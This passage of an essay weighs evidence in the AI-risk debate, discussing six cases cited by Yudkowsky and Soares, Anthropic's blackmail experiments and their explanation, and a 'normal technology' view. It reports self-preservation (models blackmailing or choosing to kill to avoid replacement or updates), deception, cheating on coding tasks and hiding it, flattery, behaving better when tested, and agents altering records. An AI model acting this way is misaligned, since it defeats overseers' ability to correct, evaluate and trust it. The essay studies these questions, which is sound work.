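Survival is evidence too, but it accumulates slowly. One defender said that being alive in twenty or thirty years would count against him. In 2024, Barnett put humanity's chance of reaching 2100 at 80 percent or more, and said MIRI put it at 20 percent or less. If we take exactly 80 and 20, reaching 2100 would favour Barnett's view by a factor of four. If the risk is the same every year, the factor would be only about 1.6 after 25 years and would reach two after 38. And if nobody builds a superintelligence in that time, survival is not evidence about what one would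 do.

### Six cases of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from current models. A page of their book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Nine out of ten models in an imaginary scenario chose to kill a person, or at least acted this out, to avoid an update.
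- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. One user said that it apologised when caught and then cheated in less obvious places.
- Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

They compare two theories. One is that AIs have "alien drives" that coincide with helpfulness only under ordinary conditions, and the other is that AIs are easy to make nice. They think the six cases fit the first theory far better. Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book, likewise says that MIRI's predictions about deception, hacking and brittle goals in current systems are coming true.

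Barnett and colleagues propose a third theory, "human drives". They note that Hitler was human, and that people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. Suppose the six cases had a 90 percent chance of occurring under either alien or human drives, and a 30 percent chance if AIs were easy to make nice. The cases would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by three to one, but wouldn't favour alien drives over human drives. The supplement has stranger examples, such as a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. It also mentions a chatbot that said it felt hunger pangs, as one would expect from a machine that imitates human writing.

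Human drives in an AI might not be much comfort. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people more intelligent, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, but it won't reassure anyone who would fear a person with that much power.

The two sides also disagree about what language models' friendly behaviour shows, which is far more common than misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares call the models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the co-worker partly from long experience of other co-workers,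 and nobody has experience of superintelligences.

The case about delusions may be the most telling of the six. ChatGPT will say, when asked in general terms, that feeding a person's delusions is harmful and wrong, but it has done so in long conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendly behaviour is without being friendly. They admit that ChatGPT may instead lose track of that knowledge hours into a conversation. They also warn against assuming that lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligence, which limits how much the six cases can prove for either side.

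### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

An AI's motives may matter less than gaps in its training. In the 2025 experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models with harmless business goals learned that their company was about to replace them or change direction. Models from every developer at least sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. This looked like the self-preservation that Omohundro had predicted.

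Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that the problem is fixable. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 used ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when the model could act, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

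If this explanation is right, we would expect the blackmail whether or not capable AIs generally try to preserve themselves, so its likelihood ratio is closer to one.

The same experiments also bear on a more basic disagreement about whether anyone can predict the preferences that training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is practically impossible. They point to evolution, which selected people for having children, yet people invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues expect training to work more reliably than evolution did, because it adjusts every connection in the network directly, while evolution could only change genes. They therefore think good behaviour should carry over to new situations fairly well.

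Kutasov and colleagues found some support for each side. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of chats in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best of the training on similar examples, even though the chats looked nothing like the test. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

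A good test score is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. In the 2025 experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. In later simulations of ordinary office use, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a change to code. Barnett and colleagues would expect developers to fix these problems as well. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect new ones to keep appearing, so the two theories might imply different numbers of new kinds of misbehaviour in each generation of models.

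### If people set the pace

The dispute so far has been about what a superintelligence would want and whether anyone can tell in advance. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question the assumption that a superintelligence's abilities would determine what happens to society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. They think many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake, *technological determinism*, the belief that superintelligence would overcome all such limits.

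Their main example is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. How soon patients benefit therefore depends on whether regulators accept faster methods, such as testing drugs in computer simulations. Two of the three made a similar case earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species.

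If Kapoor and colleagues are right, forecasting AI's consequences requires forecasting the path, including what regulators, employers and voters do. This fits the history of nuclear power, where France and the United States had similar reactors but ended up with very different shares of nuclear electricity. The argument fits harmful uses of AI less well than helpful ones, because an AI trying to seize power would not have to wait for a regulator's approval the way a drug company does. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to such dangers, and they call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks.

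They also make predictions that can soon be checked. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that will count against their model of AI progress and in favour of forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research.
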